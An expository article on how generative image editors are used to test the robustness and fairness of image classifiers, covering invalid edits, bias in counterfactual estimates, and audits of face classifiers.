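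Images from a conditional GAN reduced the classifier's accuracy from 46% to 42%. On two versions with more correlated features, accuracy fell from 43% to 31% and from 28% to 18%. A conditional autoencoder helped on two of the three datasets and slightly hurt on the other. Poor image quality could also explain the losses. But when Reddy and colleagues used a generator designed to separate correlated attributes, accuracy rose to between 66% and 92%, so better images can help on this task. (They also gave the classifier an extra training objective, which may account for part of the gain.)

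### Edits that change the correct answer

If the generative model removes a person's smile while adding glasses, "not smiling" becomes the correct prediction. A tester who keeps the original "smiling" label will count that prediction as an error.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, tested five programs that alter images until a classifier makes a mistake. The programs started from images of a known class, such as the digit 5, and assumed that the altered images still belonged to it. To measure how often that assumption failed, Riccio and Tonella showed the altered images to 220 people, with two people judging each image. For photographs of house numbers, people still saw the original digit in only 38% of the recognizable images, averaged over the programs.

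One of the programs, Sinvad, searches the latent codes of a generative model. People recognized 90% of its house-number images as digits, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. One image had become a 1, so a classifier that predicted 1 was right. An image can therefore look valid and still have the wrong label. These programs search for changes in prediction, though, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary edit that adds glasses would also change a smile.

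An error in the edit can penalize the better classifier. Suppose an editor mistakenly turns 100 smiling faces into neutral ones, but the test still labels them as smiling. A classifier that correctly recognizes 95 of them as neutral is marked wrong 95 times, while one that recognizes only 70 is marked wrong 70 times and looks more robust.

The same problem affects networks that outline organs. Pérez-García and colleagues wanted to add diseases to X-rays of healthy lungs and reuse the original lung outlines as the correct answers. But an editor controlled only by text moved the borders of the lungs, so a network that traced the new borders perfectly would have lost points.

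### Editors that produce only typical images

An editor can draw every pair of glasses convincingly and still make the test too easy. Suppose 5% of real glasses are dark sunglasses, and a smile classifier fails on all faces with sunglasses and on 1% of faces with other glasses. The true failure rate for faces with glasses is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. If the editor draws only thin frames, the tester measures a failure rate of 1%.

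*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) describes two reasons generators lose variety. GANs can undergo mode collapse, where they learn only some of the features in their training images. In diffusion models, strong guidance produces images that match the request more closely but may vary less. Maryam and colleagues didn't measure how many rare failures a less varied generator would miss.

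### Why a worst-case search finds editor errors

A search for failures keeps only the images that the classifier gets wrong, and some of those will be the editor's mistakes. Let e be the share of the editor's images that are faulty, q the share of faulty images on which the test records a failure, and r the classifier's true failure rate on the other images. If the search draws images at random and keeps the failures, then

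share of failures caused by the editor = e·q / [e·q + (1 − e)·r]

Suppose that 1% of the edited images are faulty and that half of those produce a failure. If the classifier fails on 5% of the correct images, faulty edits cause 9% of the recorded failures. If it fails on only 0.1% of the correct images, they cause 83%. A recorded failure is therefore weaker evidence of a flaw in the classifier when the classifier is more robust.

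These faulty edits add only half a percentage point to the average failure rate over all images, but a search that tries 1,000 independent images has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. A guided search may find them sooner, because it moves towards any image that lowers the correct class's score, whether or not that image could be real.

Maryam and colleagues ran such a search with an autoencoder, a GAN and a diffusion model. They started from images that the classifier got right. In each round, their algorithm kept the 10 latent codes, out of 25, that brought the classifier closest to a mistake, then recombined them and altered them at random. It stopped at the first mistake or after 250 rounds. To avoid unrealistic images, it also kept the codes within the range observed for each generator. Afterwards, 364 people judged the results, two for each image. These are the counts for house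 numbers, with small and large random alterations:

| Editor and alteration | Starting images | Recorded failures | Recognizable digits | Original digit preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, small | 66 | 33 | 17 | 7 |
| Autoencoder, large | 66 | 66 | 26 | 8 |
| GAN, small | 84 | 36 | 11 | 5 |
| GAN, large | 84 | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| Diffusion model, small | 95 | 66 | 26 | 15 |
| Diffusion model, large | 95 | 95 | 22 | 4 |

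The last column contains the confirmed failures. When the diffusion model made larger alterations, the search recorded more images that the classifier got wrong (95, up from 66), but fewer were confirmed as real failures (4, down from 15). Some of the unconfirmed images may also be real failures, because Maryam and colleagues left out images when the two judges disagreed about whether they showed a valid digit.

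All six rows are for the same classifier. With large alterations, it failed on 99% to 100% of the starting images for every editor. The confirmed rates were 12% for the autoencoder, 18% for the GAN and 4% for the diffusion model. The starting images differed between editors, so the editor may not explain all of this spread.

The results were much better where the editor suited the images. When the diffusion model made large alterations to photographs of pizza, people confirmed 63 of the 73 recorded failures. For handwritten digits edited by the autoencoder, larger alterations raised the number of confirmed failures from 2 to 36.

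### Can a biased test still rank two classifiers?

A tester may only want to know which of two classifiers is more robust. It is tempting to think that using the same editor for both makes its errors cancel. For classifiers A and B,

measured difference = true difference + (bias for A − bias for B)

Errors in the edits cancel out of a comparison between two classifiers only if they change both robustness scores by the same amount. If they don't, the ranking can still be correct, as long as the changes differ by less than the true difference in robustness.

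In an invented example, a tester adds glasses to 1,000 faces. With perfect edits, classifier A would flip on 50 of them and B on 80, so A is more robust. The editor, however, makes three kinds of mistake:

- On 200 images, it makes no visible change. These include 20% of each classifier's true flips, 10 for A and 16 for B.
- On 100 other images, it also changes the background. This flips A on 30 of them and B on none.
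- On 20 more, it removes the smile. Both classifiers correctly change their prediction, and the test counts 20 flips for each.

The groups don't overlap, and neither classifier has any true flips among the images with a changed background or a removed smile. The tester then counts:

| Images | Number | Flips of A | Flips of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct edit | 680 | 40 | 64 |
| No visible change | 200 | 0 | 0 |
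| Background changed | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Smile removed | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 90 | 84 |

The measured flip rates are 9.0% for A and 8.4% for B, so B appears more robust even though it is less robust than A. B's measured rate is close to its true rate of 8% only because its 16 missed flips offset most of its 20 false ones. A has 50 false flips and only 10 missed ones, so its measured rate is too high.

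The reversal doesn't depend on how the true flips are distributed across the groups. If they were spread evenly over all the groups, and the changed background flipped A's prediction on 30 more images, A would have 89 flips and B about 82.

The failed edits alone would have kept A ahead, with 40 flips to B's 64. The removed smiles would have added 20 flips to each, raising the totals to 60 and 84 and leaving the gap at 24. The background reverses the ranking because it affects only A and flips it on more than 24 images.

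Failed edits can also reverse a ranking if they hide many more of one classifier's failures than of the other's. Suppose the editor can't add glasses to faces turned to the side, and such faces account for 60 of B's 80 true flips but none of A's 50. Among the correct edits, A would have 50 flips and B only 20, so B would appear more robust. Edits that mistakenly remove a smile can also reverse the ranking if the more robust classifier recognizes the new expression much more often than the other does.

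A shared leak or artefact is most misleading when the two classifiers were trained differently. If B's training included blurred images and A's did not, a blurry editor will probably favour B. If A's training data, but not B's, had the same association between glasses and background as the editor's, the leak will probably count against A. A worst-case search also gives the two classifiers different images, so one may fail mainly because of real weaknesses and the other mainly because of editor errors.

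## How large is the bias when the correct edit is known?

Measuring the bias of a robustness score requires the true counterfactual x*. This is rarely available for photographs, but a program that draws images can redraw each image with one attribute changed and everything else the same. The bias is the difference between the classifier's robustness score on the redrawn images and its score on the editor's images. Goyal and colleagues measured it this way in 2019 for three kinds of image.

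### The causal concept effect

The quantity they wanted to estimate is the causal concept effect of an attribute A on a classifier f:

CaCE(A, f) = E[f(x) | do(A = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(A = 0)]

A "concept" here is an attribute that people can name, such as the presence of a bicycle. In the invented collection of portraits and snapshots, the effect of glasses was zero. An effect of 1 would mean that the attribute alone decides the prediction. The averages are taken over images from a particular generating process, so the same classifier can have different effects under different processes. For example, a car pasted onto a street scene may change the classifier's output more or less than a car that was parked there when someone took the picture.

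Goyal and colleagues gave their conditional variational autoencoder the image's class label as well as the attribute, and estimated the effect in two ways:

- **Generated pairs.** Decode the same random latent code with and without the attribute, and average the difference in the classifier's score over many codes.
- **Real image against its edit.** Compare the score of a real image with the score of its edited version, always subtracting the score without the attribute from the score with it.

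The second estimator works on chosen images, such as those the classifier gets wrong, but it requires editing them. Dash and colleagues point out that editing a given image is harder than generating new images under an intervention, because everything except the attribute has to match the original.

### Bars, pasted objects and digits

In the first dataset, each image contains one bar. Its orientation is the class and its colour, red or green, is the attribute. For the second dataset, Goyal and colleagues cut an object out of one photograph and pasted it onto photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place. They chose these two easily confused classes because, with more distinct classes, the object's true effect on the classifiers' output was zero.

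In both datasets, they varied how often the attribute occurred in each class and trained a new classifier on each version. The first percentage below is for horizontal bars or bathrooms, and the second is for vertical bars or showers.

| Images | Share with the attribute | True effect | Generated pairs | Real image against its edit | Plain group comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
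| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Pasted objects | 60% / 40% | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.230 |
| Pasted objects | 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 |
| Pasted objects | 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |
| Pasted objects | 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 |

The group comparison, which uses only unedited images, overestimates the effect in every row. The first row shows why. If the two classes are equally large, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal. A classifier that ignores colour and is always right will therefore score red bars 0.2 higher on average, which is almost exactly the reported gap.

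Estimates from the generated pairs are within about 0.06 of the truth in every row. They overestimate the effect for all four versions of the bars and underestimate it for three of the four versions of the pasted objects, so a tester couldn't remove the bias by always adjusting the result in the same direction.

This is a good result, but the test was easy for the editor. The only feature that Goyal and colleagues correlated with the attribute was the class, and the editor received the class as a label, so it could hold a bar's orientation fixed while changing the colour. In the glasses example, this would be like having a label for the occasion of every photograph. The experiment doesn't measure how far off the estimate would be if the confounding feature had no label, as is usual with real photographs.

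The third dataset contains coloured handwritten digits. Each digit has its own average colour, and less variation around that average means a stronger association between colour and digit. With ten classes and 13 colours, Goyal and colleagues measured the absolute change in each class probability and averaged these changes over the classes. The highest possible value is 0.2, which occurs when a classifier goes from certainty about one digit to certainty about another, because two of the ten probabilities then change by 1.

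Across seven strengths of association, the true effect ranged from 0.058 to 0.094. The estimate from generated pairs was 3% to 5% too high, and the estimate from comparing real images with their edits was 4% to 7% too high. These overestimates may arise because the score uses absolute changes, so random errors in the edits add to it instead of cancelling. The group comparison was 64% to 111% too high.

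The bias also depended on the quality of the editor. Goyal and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with a simpler encoder that had no convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in images. The estimates from the convolutional version were between 8% and 49% closer to the truth.

### Why comparing with the original can halve the effect

Goyal and colleagues don't fully explain why the second estimator often finds only about half of the true effect on the bars and pasted objects. The cause may be reconstruction error. Suppose the classifier gives a red horizontal bar a score of 1 for "horizontal" and would give the same bar in green a score of 0.4. If the decoder draws colours too faintly, the classifier may rely more on orientation and give the edited green bar a score of 0.7. The measured effect would then be 0.3 instead of 0.6.

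But the published numbers suggest that reconstruction is not the main cause for the bars. In the 99% / 1% version, the group comparison is 1.00, so real red bars must score close to 1 and real green bars close to 0. The green edit of the red bar discussed earlier scores 0.7. The editor's red reconstruction of that bar can't score above 1, so comparing the two generated images would give an effect of at most 0.3. The same limit applies in reverse to green bars. Yet pairs generated from random codes gave 0.59. If the estimates come from the same set of images, the codes inferred from real bars must have produced weaker colour changes than the random codes. This supports the other explanation, that inferred codes retain some of the old colour.

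Doubling the result wouldn't correct the bias, whatever its cause. In the 99% / 50% versions, the second estimator found 89% of the true effect for the pasted objects but only about 10% for the bars. A tester who had only the result for the bars, 0.04, would conclude that the classifier practically ignores colour, although changing the colour moves its score by 0.39 on average.

### When another editor supplies the truth

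The fourth dataset was CelebA, whose images can't be redrawn to show the correct edit. Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers to label faces as male or female, using photographs chosen so that blond hair was more common among the women. They approximated the correct edit with StarGAN, which changes hair colour realistically, and compared each real test image with its StarGAN edit.

| Blond women / blond men | StarGAN ("truth") | Generated pairs | Real image against its edit | Plain group comparison |
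|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.152 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.468 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.642 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.448 | 0.537 | 0.440 | 0.706 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.174 | 0.376 |

Here the second estimator looks almost perfect, and the generated pairs are up to 0.09 too high. This reverses the order found on the bars and pasted objects, and the data can't show why. The autoencoder may edit faces better than bars. But the StarGAN value also compares real images with their edits, so it can contain the same kind of error as the second estimator. If both are too low by a similar amount, the higher values from the generated pairs could be closer to the real effect.

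StarGAN and the autoencoder have different designs and tend to make different mistakes, so their agreement makes it unlikely that the result comes from a flaw peculiar to one of them, such as the autoencoder's blur. Agreement is much weaker evidence against errors that both editors share. Suppose that hair colour really changes the score by 0.40, and that both editors learned from celebrity photographs to add some make-up along with blond hair, which changes the score by another 0.12. Both would give 0.52. Pan and Bareinboim showed that models can reproduce the same images and still imply different counterfactuals, so two editors may agree mainly because similar training has led them to the same one of many possible answers. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because at least one of the editors must then be wrong.

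Goyal and colleagues had no second editor for eyeglasses, and they give only examples. One classifier was trained on photographs in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. Its score for "woman" on a face with glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.40 after the autoencoder removed the glasses. It is unknown how much of this drop of 0.48 comes from the glasses and how much from other changes to the face.

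### Training the editor on confounded data

In the bar and object experiments, the editor handled strong confounding because it had a label for the class. Reddy and colleagues also had labels for the features of their confounded digits, but they measured whether generated images helped a classifier. Images from their conditional GAN lowered accuracy on all three datasets, and its samples show that it hadn't separated the confounded features.

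Images from an autoencoder with a heavier penalty on information in its latent code raised accuracy on three datasets, from 46% to 51%, from 43% to 52% and from 28% to 34%. Images from an ordinary conditional autoencoder helped on only two of them. This fits the idea that an unwanted feature can survive an edit by staying in the latent code.

Reddy and colleagues' own method avoids some of the confounding by selecting the images used to train the editor. Suppose most 7s in the training data are red. The method collects the red 7s and the few red digits that are not 7s, and trains an editor to turn the second group into the first. Both groups are red, so training does not reward changing the colour. Two pretrained networks also penalize the editor if the digit stays the same or the colour changes. The trained editor can then turn a green 9 into a green 7.

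They also tried this on CelebA, testing a hair-colour classifier on blond men, who make up only about 4% of the men in the dataset. The ordinary classifier was 70.6% accurate on them, though this varied by about 7 points between runs. Adding 10,000 edited images of men with blond hair raised accuracy to 79.6%. Without the two extra networks in the editor, it was 73.7%. Without the extra training objective for the classifier, it was still 78.7%, so on this dataset most of the gain came from the edited images. This is still only indirect evidence of the edits' accuracy, because a classifier can learn something useful from edits that differ from the true counterfactuals.

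To say how confounded a dataset is, Reddy and colleagues compare two distributions: that of one attribute when another is observed at some value, and that of the same attribute when an intervention sets the other to this value. If the attributes don't cause each other, the intervention has no effect on the first attribute, and the total over both directions simplifies to

confounding(Aᵢ, Aⱼ) = 2 · I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ)

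where I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one attribute reveals about the other. Reddy and colleagues describe this as proportional to the correlation, but their own measurements rise much faster. For colour and digit, correlations of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.95 gave values of 0.07, 1.24 and 4.04. An editor that works at a correlation of 0.5 may therefore face a much harder task at 0.95.

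### What a wrong causal graph does

In these datasets, the attributes don't affect each other. When they do, the correct edit also has to change whatever the target attribute causes. In 2026, medical imaging researchers compared three ways of choosing the attribute values for an edit:

- Deterministic conditioning changes only the target attribute.
- Undirected conditioning also updates the other attributes to match the associations in the data, without regard to which attribute causes which.
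- Causal conditioning updates only the attributes that the target affects according to a causal graph.

The researchers wrote four generating processes for coloured digits, so they knew the correct causal graph and the distribution of every attribute given its causes. After each edit, an attribute predictor predicted the other attributes from the image, and the researchers calculated the log-likelihood of the predicted values under the known process. Higher values, which here are closer to zero, are better. In the simplest process, the digit affects both the foreground and background colours.

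| Edit | Measured attribute | Deterministic | Undirected | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the digit | Foreground colour | −2.56 | −1.52 | −1.51 |
| Change the digit | Background colour | −2.55 | −1.75 | −1.72 |
| Change the foreground colour | Background colour | −1.15 | −2.12 | −1.14 |
| Change the background colour | Foreground colour | −1.04 | −2.72 | −1.04 |

Deterministic conditioning fails when the digit changes, because it keeps the old colours. When a colour changes, undirected conditioning fails because the new colour counts as evidence of a different digit, so the other colour changes too. Undirected conditioning also reduced the probability of the original digit by 0.16–0.17. Causal conditioning was best or nearly best in all cases.

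The researchers then reversed the arrows in one of the four graphs and left the data unchanged. Causal conditioning did as badly as the worse of the other two methods in each comparison. With the arrows reversed, it changes the edited attribute's causes but not its effects, so it combines both kinds of failure. Someone who is unsure of the graph may therefore be better off without causal conditioning, as the researchers suggest.

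Whether deterministic conditioning is wrong for a robustness test depends on the tester's question, as in the example of the man whose hair may or may not turn grey. Its low scores in the table count as errors only if that question includes the consequences of the change.

Even with the correct graph, the edited image may not follow it. On the digits, causal conditioning never changed the original digit when a colour changed, but this was guaranteed by design because the researchers read the digit from the model's list of attributes, not from the image. They also edited real chest X-rays, using a graph in which age and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) both affect lung size, so editing lung size should leave the effusion unchanged. According to an attribute predictor, the effusion label still flipped in about 31% of the images with causal conditioning, 32% with deterministic conditioning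 and 56% with undirected conditioning. The predictor's mistakes may explain some of these flips, but when the researchers edited the effusion itself, the predictor's output differed from the requested value only 6% to 7% of the time.

### Classifiers with a known bias

A tester can also control the classifier instead of the images. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, built biases of increasing strength into classifiers that detect pleural effusion and checked whether scores on edited X-rays increased with the bias. They edited each X-ray to show both sexes at eight ages, which gave 16 versions per patient.

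One series of classifiers had 0.5, 1 or 2 added to the log-odds of disease for female patients. Two other series were trained after removing images so that disease became associated with sex or with older age. Together with the unbiased classifier, these gave nine steps from a weaker bias to a stronger one. Averaged over three runs, the test loss on unedited images rose in 6.33 of the nine steps. The average loss over all edited versions rose in 8.66, and the loss of each patient's average prediction rose in 8.33. The loss on only the worst version of each X-ray was less reliable, rising in 7.33.

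So edited images can reveal biases that an ordinary test misses, at least when the same editor tests every classifier. The experiment checks only whether the scores are in the right order, not whether they are the right size. It is also a weak test of the editor in the first series, where the added amount depends on the recorded sex and not on anything in the image, so an editor that failed to change a patient's apparent sex could still pass. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that their scores depend on the realism and causal validity of the edits.

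### From drawn images to photographs

The pasted objects come closest to ordinary photographs because the rooms are real, but the true effect there is the effect of pasting in an object. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026), which describes a benchmark of computer-rendered scenes, warns that composited images can have halos at the edges and small colour changes. A classifier could learn to detect these traces instead of the object. A real object left in the bathroom would also vary in size and position, cast a shadow and perhaps hide something that matters, so an editor would have much more to get right.

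More realistic tests with known answers are becoming available. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (2026) compares generated images with paired correct ones from simulated scenes, and *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI* (2026) extends the approach to simulated brain scans. For real scans, a correct image is generally unavailable, as *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) notes. Even when x* is known, *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* points out that the average pixel error mixes poor reconstruction with wrong consequences of the edit, so a sharper image can have a lower error without being a better counterfactual. For a robustness score, the tester should also run the classifier on the generated and correct images and compare its outputs, as Goyal and colleagues did.

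The errors in these experiments would probably differ in size on photographs. Goyal and colleagues used a 2019 autoencoder, and later editors produce much better images. But a drawn bar has only one colour and one orientation, both labelled without error, whereas a face has many features that no label records. An editor that does well on bars may still move the mouth when it adds glasses to a face. Failure on bars is more informative, because there is little reason to trust an estimator with glasses if it misses most of a simple colour change.

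## What have audits of face classifiers found, and what else could explain the findings?

Researchers began testing face classifiers with GAN edits around 2019, and the audits described here appeared between then and 2023. None of the researchers could compare an edited face with its true counterfactual, so each finding has at least two explanations. The classifier may react to the attribute or to something else that the editor changed. The audits differ mainly in how well they separate these explanations. Their results are dated, because editors have improved a great deal and the companies whose services one audit tested have probably changed them since.

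### Make-up, hair colour and pale skin

On real photographs, the smile classifier of Denton and colleagues made different mistakes depending on what else was in the picture:

| Celebrity photographs | Unsmiling faces classified as smiling | Smiling faces classified as not smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy make-up | 19.0% | 4.1% |
| No heavy make-up | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Goatee | 10.5% | 13.0% |
| No goatee | 14.7% | 6.7% |

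The classifier was more likely to label a face "smiling" if it had heavy make-up, and less likely if it had a goatee. The make-up itself may cause the higher rate, but so may anything that often accompanies make-up in pictures of celebrities, such as the occasion.

Denton and colleagues therefore edited generated faces along latent directions for five attributes. They computed each direction from up to 800 photographs with the attribute and 800 without it. The average score changed roughly in proportion to the size of the edit. Some predictions flipped when the edit changed age, blond hair, beard shadow or make-up, although the mouths looked the same. The paper plots the sensitivities as curves without listing their values, so it's hard to say how much each attribute mattered.

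Denton and colleagues noted that something else in the images may also have changed. They checked the mouths by eye on randomly generated examples, which rules out an obvious change of expression but not a slight one. Their make-up edits also changed the hair, which may partly explain the classifier's response to those edits. The GAN and the classifier were both trained on CelebA. For future tests, they recommended training the generator on a larger and more diverse set of faces than the classifier's.

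Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser (2020), in *Plausible Counterfactuals*, used a search algorithm to choose the edits in their audit of a classifier that labels faces as male or female. The algorithm adjusted the 13 attribute values of the editor, AttGAN, with three aims: to make the classifier wrong, to keep AttGAN's discriminator rating the image as real, and to change the attributes as little as possible. These aims conflict, so the search returned a range of compromises for each face.

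The edits often gave men blond hair to make the classifier label them female, and darkened women's hair to make it label them male. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser suspected that the classifier had learned to use hair colour because CelebA contains many blond women. When they retrained it without any blond women, hair colour seemed to matter less, though it still somewhat influenced the edits of women.

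The retraining is useful evidence because the editor stayed the same, so a change in which edits succeed probably comes from the classifier. But the paper illustrates each experiment with only two faces and gives no failure rates. A bigger problem is that AttGAN's 13 attributes include gender, and Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser don't describe any step that kept it fixed. If an edit makes a man look like a woman, the classifier is right to answer "female". In the second experiment, the classifier's confidence that a man was male fell sharply even when his hair didn't turn blond, as one would expect if the edits had also made his face more feminine.

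Dash and colleagues did more to validate their editor, ImageCFGen, before they audited the "attractive" classifier with it. ImageCFGen is a GAN with an encoder. Its discriminator receives an image, a code and the labels, and is trained to distinguish real images paired with codes inferred by the encoder from generated images paired with the random codes that produced them. Dash and colleagues tested the editor on handwritten digits whose thickness affects their brightness. They requested random attribute values and measured how far the edited digits were from those values. ImageCFGen's median error was 11.0 for brightness and 0.40 for thickness, compared with 12.4 and 0.26 for the deep structural causal model of Pawlowski and colleagues. Dash and colleagues call the two methods comparable, although ImageCFGen's median error in thickness was more than 50% larger.

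This test on handwritten digits is a reasonable check of whether ImageCFGen makes the requested changes. It is much weaker evidence about faces, because four labels (thickness, brightness, slant and digit) describe much of how handwritten digits vary, while CelebA's 40 labels leave out much of what varies between photographs of people.

Editing faces to have pale skin produced a positive bias whichever hair colour came with it, meaning that more images flipped to "attractive" than away from it.

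| Hair colour set by the edit | Bias, hair only | Bias, hair and pale skin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.018 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
| Brown | 0.041 | 0.164 | 0.123 |
| Blond | −0.020 | 0.073 | 0.093 |

(For blond hair with pale skin, one sentence in the paper has most flips going the other way, but the paper's tables agree on a positive value.)

The classifier may really favour pale skin. It is unlikely to be reacting to overall brightness, since brightening the whole picture produced almost no bias. But if pale celebrities in the training photographs also tend to have smoother skin, more make-up or softer light on their faces, the editor may have added those too. Dash and colleagues asked people to pick the edited image out of pairs, and people chose correctly 50.15% of the time, no better than guessing. That is good evidence against obvious artefacts, but a pale face with added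 lipstick can look just as real as one without. The paper also calls the editor's reconstructions "original", so both images in each pair were probably generated, and artefacts common to both would not have helped people tell them apart.

They also edited age, using a causal graph in which age affects grey hair, receding hairlines and eyeglasses. Making faces old gave a bias of −0.136, and making them young gave a bias of 0.087. These figures include the effect of the eyeglasses on the classifier.

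Dash and colleagues then retrained the classifier to give the same output before and after the edits. The bias for brown hair with pale skin fell from 0.154 to 0.012, while accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.3%. Since the same editor produced the training and test images, the classifier may have learned to ignore only the changes ImageCFGen makes when it makes skin pale, and not pale skin in general. They also claim to prove that a classifier with zero bias is counterfactually fair, meaning that changing the attribute wouldn't change the prediction for anyone. This doesn't follow, because bias can be zero when predictions flip in opposite directions and cancel out. They warn that a biased editor can invalidate the analysis and that their method isn't ready for deployment.

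### Asking people what changed

Researchers can check whether a make-up edit also changed the hair by asking people to compare the two images. Denton and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind but left the study for later. Balakrishnan and colleagues collected such judgements on a large scale in 2020.

They used StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on portraits from the photo site Flickr, to make 1,000 "transects", grids of synthetic faces that start from one latent code and differ in chosen attributes. Each transect had eight faces, one for every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. To find the latent directions that change these attributes, they had people rate 5,000 generated faces, because an automatic classifier's biases would have affected the directions. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. They removed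 this effect in their examples by adjusting each direction until, according to their linear models, it no longer changed the other attributes.

People then rated all 8,000 faces in the transects for gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, make-up, smiling, hair length and how fake the image looked, with five ratings per attribute for each face. Together with the first 5,000 faces, this took 520,000 ratings and cost about $6,200 at 1.2 cents each. The correct answer came from the ratings rather than the editor's settings, so if the editor was set to produce a woman and people saw a man, the face counted as male. Balakrishnan and colleagues dropped faces that looked fake or ambiguous, along with children and teenagers, which left 5,335 images.

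Auditors can also use the ratings to adjust for unintended changes. StyleGAN2 often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair. Suppose a gender classifier gets 20% of short-haired men wrong, and that longer hair alone raises the error to 30%, while longer hair with a beard lowers it to 10%. If half the edited men grow a beard, the average error stays at 20%, and hair length seems not to matter. Using the ratings to compare only the beardless men reveals the 10-point increase.

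Balakrishnan and colleagues made this adjustment for all the rated attributes at once with a logistic regression:

log[P(error) / (1 − P(error))] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₇x₁₇

Each x is 1 if the face has a certain attribute, such as a beard, and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient β is the change in the log-odds of an error when x changes from 0 to 1 and the other attributes stay the same. The paper lists three conditions for reading β as a causal effect: the model must fit the data reasonably well, it must include every relevant attribute, and it must leave out any attribute that the one being studied influences.

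They tested two gender classifiers of their own, one trained on CelebA and one on FairFace, a dataset designed to be more balanced. On portraits of parliamentarians, both made by far the most errors on dark-skinned women, as commercial systems had in the earlier study. On the transects, facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects, while skin colour had a negligible effect. Women with short hair were harder to classify than women with longer hair, whatever their skin colour. The portrait results suggest adding dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas the transect results suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

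The same classifiers produced both patterns, so the difference must come from the images or the analysis. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute it to the correlation between hair length and skin colour in the portraits, which is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. StyleGAN2 tended to add earrings when it turned dark-skinned men into women. The earrings could have helped the classifiers recognize those women and hidden a real effect of skin colour, and no regression could adjust for them because nobody had rated them. StyleGAN2 was also trained mostly on White faces, so its dark-skinned faces may resemble light-skinned ones with a darker tone. The parliamentarians came from Scandinavia and Africa and probably differed in facial features and lighting as well. The classifiers could therefore have real difficulty with dark-skinned women even though skin tone had a negligible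 effect in the transects.

The choice of threshold may explain part of the gender effect. At a threshold of 0.5, most errors were on women, but a threshold of 0.8 gave the fewest errors overall.

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, extended the approach to systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. This introduced a new difficulty, because synthetic faces don't depict real people and so there is no true answer to whether two of them show the same person.

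Liang and colleagues began with 100 generated faces and made six versions of each, one for every combination of gender (male or female) and race (White, Black or East Asian). They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each version, which gave 10,200 images. They paired these images into 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same race and gender. Nine people judged each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest judgements, averaged the other five and counted the pair as the same person if the average was close enough to "same". Including ratings of single images, they collected 555,000 annotations.

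One audit measured how often three publicly available recognition models failed to match two images of the same person and how often they matched images of different people. All three models made the fewest errors on White faces. One did markedly worse on Black women when the pose changed, and all three did worst on Black men when the age changed. Error rates differed much less between groups when only the lighting changed.

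The generator could produce this pattern without any bias in the models. If it draws Black faces with less variety, two supposedly different Black people will look more alike, and a model will confuse them more often. The annotators' judgements of similarity didn't differ measurably between groups, which is some evidence against this explanation. But people are usually better at telling apart faces from their own group, and Liang and colleagues couldn't ensure that the annotators came from different parts of the world. Annotators may also have relied on hairstyles, which can be almost identical in faces made from the same starting point. When the researchers removed the hair from the images, the trends were similar.

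The 2023 audit was less careful than the 2020 transects in one respect. Liang and colleagues found the directions for race and gender by labelling 100,000 generated faces with an automatic classifier, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues had generally avoided automatic labels. Liang and colleagues partly compensated by having a person check whether the resulting faces looked realistic and had the intended race and gender.

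Their finding on race doesn't contradict the negligible effect of skin colour in the transects. Recognizing a person is a different task from classifying gender, and their edits changed facial features as well as skin.

### Can a test change someone's gender or race?

Some critics reject counterfactuals that change a person's race or gender. As Denton and colleagues summarize the argument, treating social groups as causes in this way misunderstands how race works in society. A hat can be removed without changing anything else about the person, but if gender consists partly of hairstyle, clothes, make-up and how others treat someone, nothing well defined is left to change when those are held fixed. An image-editing model used to change gender will change whichever features go with the label in its training data, and these are often stereotypes.

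Denton and colleagues reply that tests should edit only visible features. Having a beard is correlated with being a man, but in their view it neither makes someone a man nor follows from being one. A tester can add a beard to a face and report how the smile score changes without claiming anything about men. Denton and colleagues therefore didn't edit CelebA's "male" attribute, and they advise other researchers against editing such categories. Dash and colleagues also left out the attribute, because including it would have meant writing social conventions into the causal graph.

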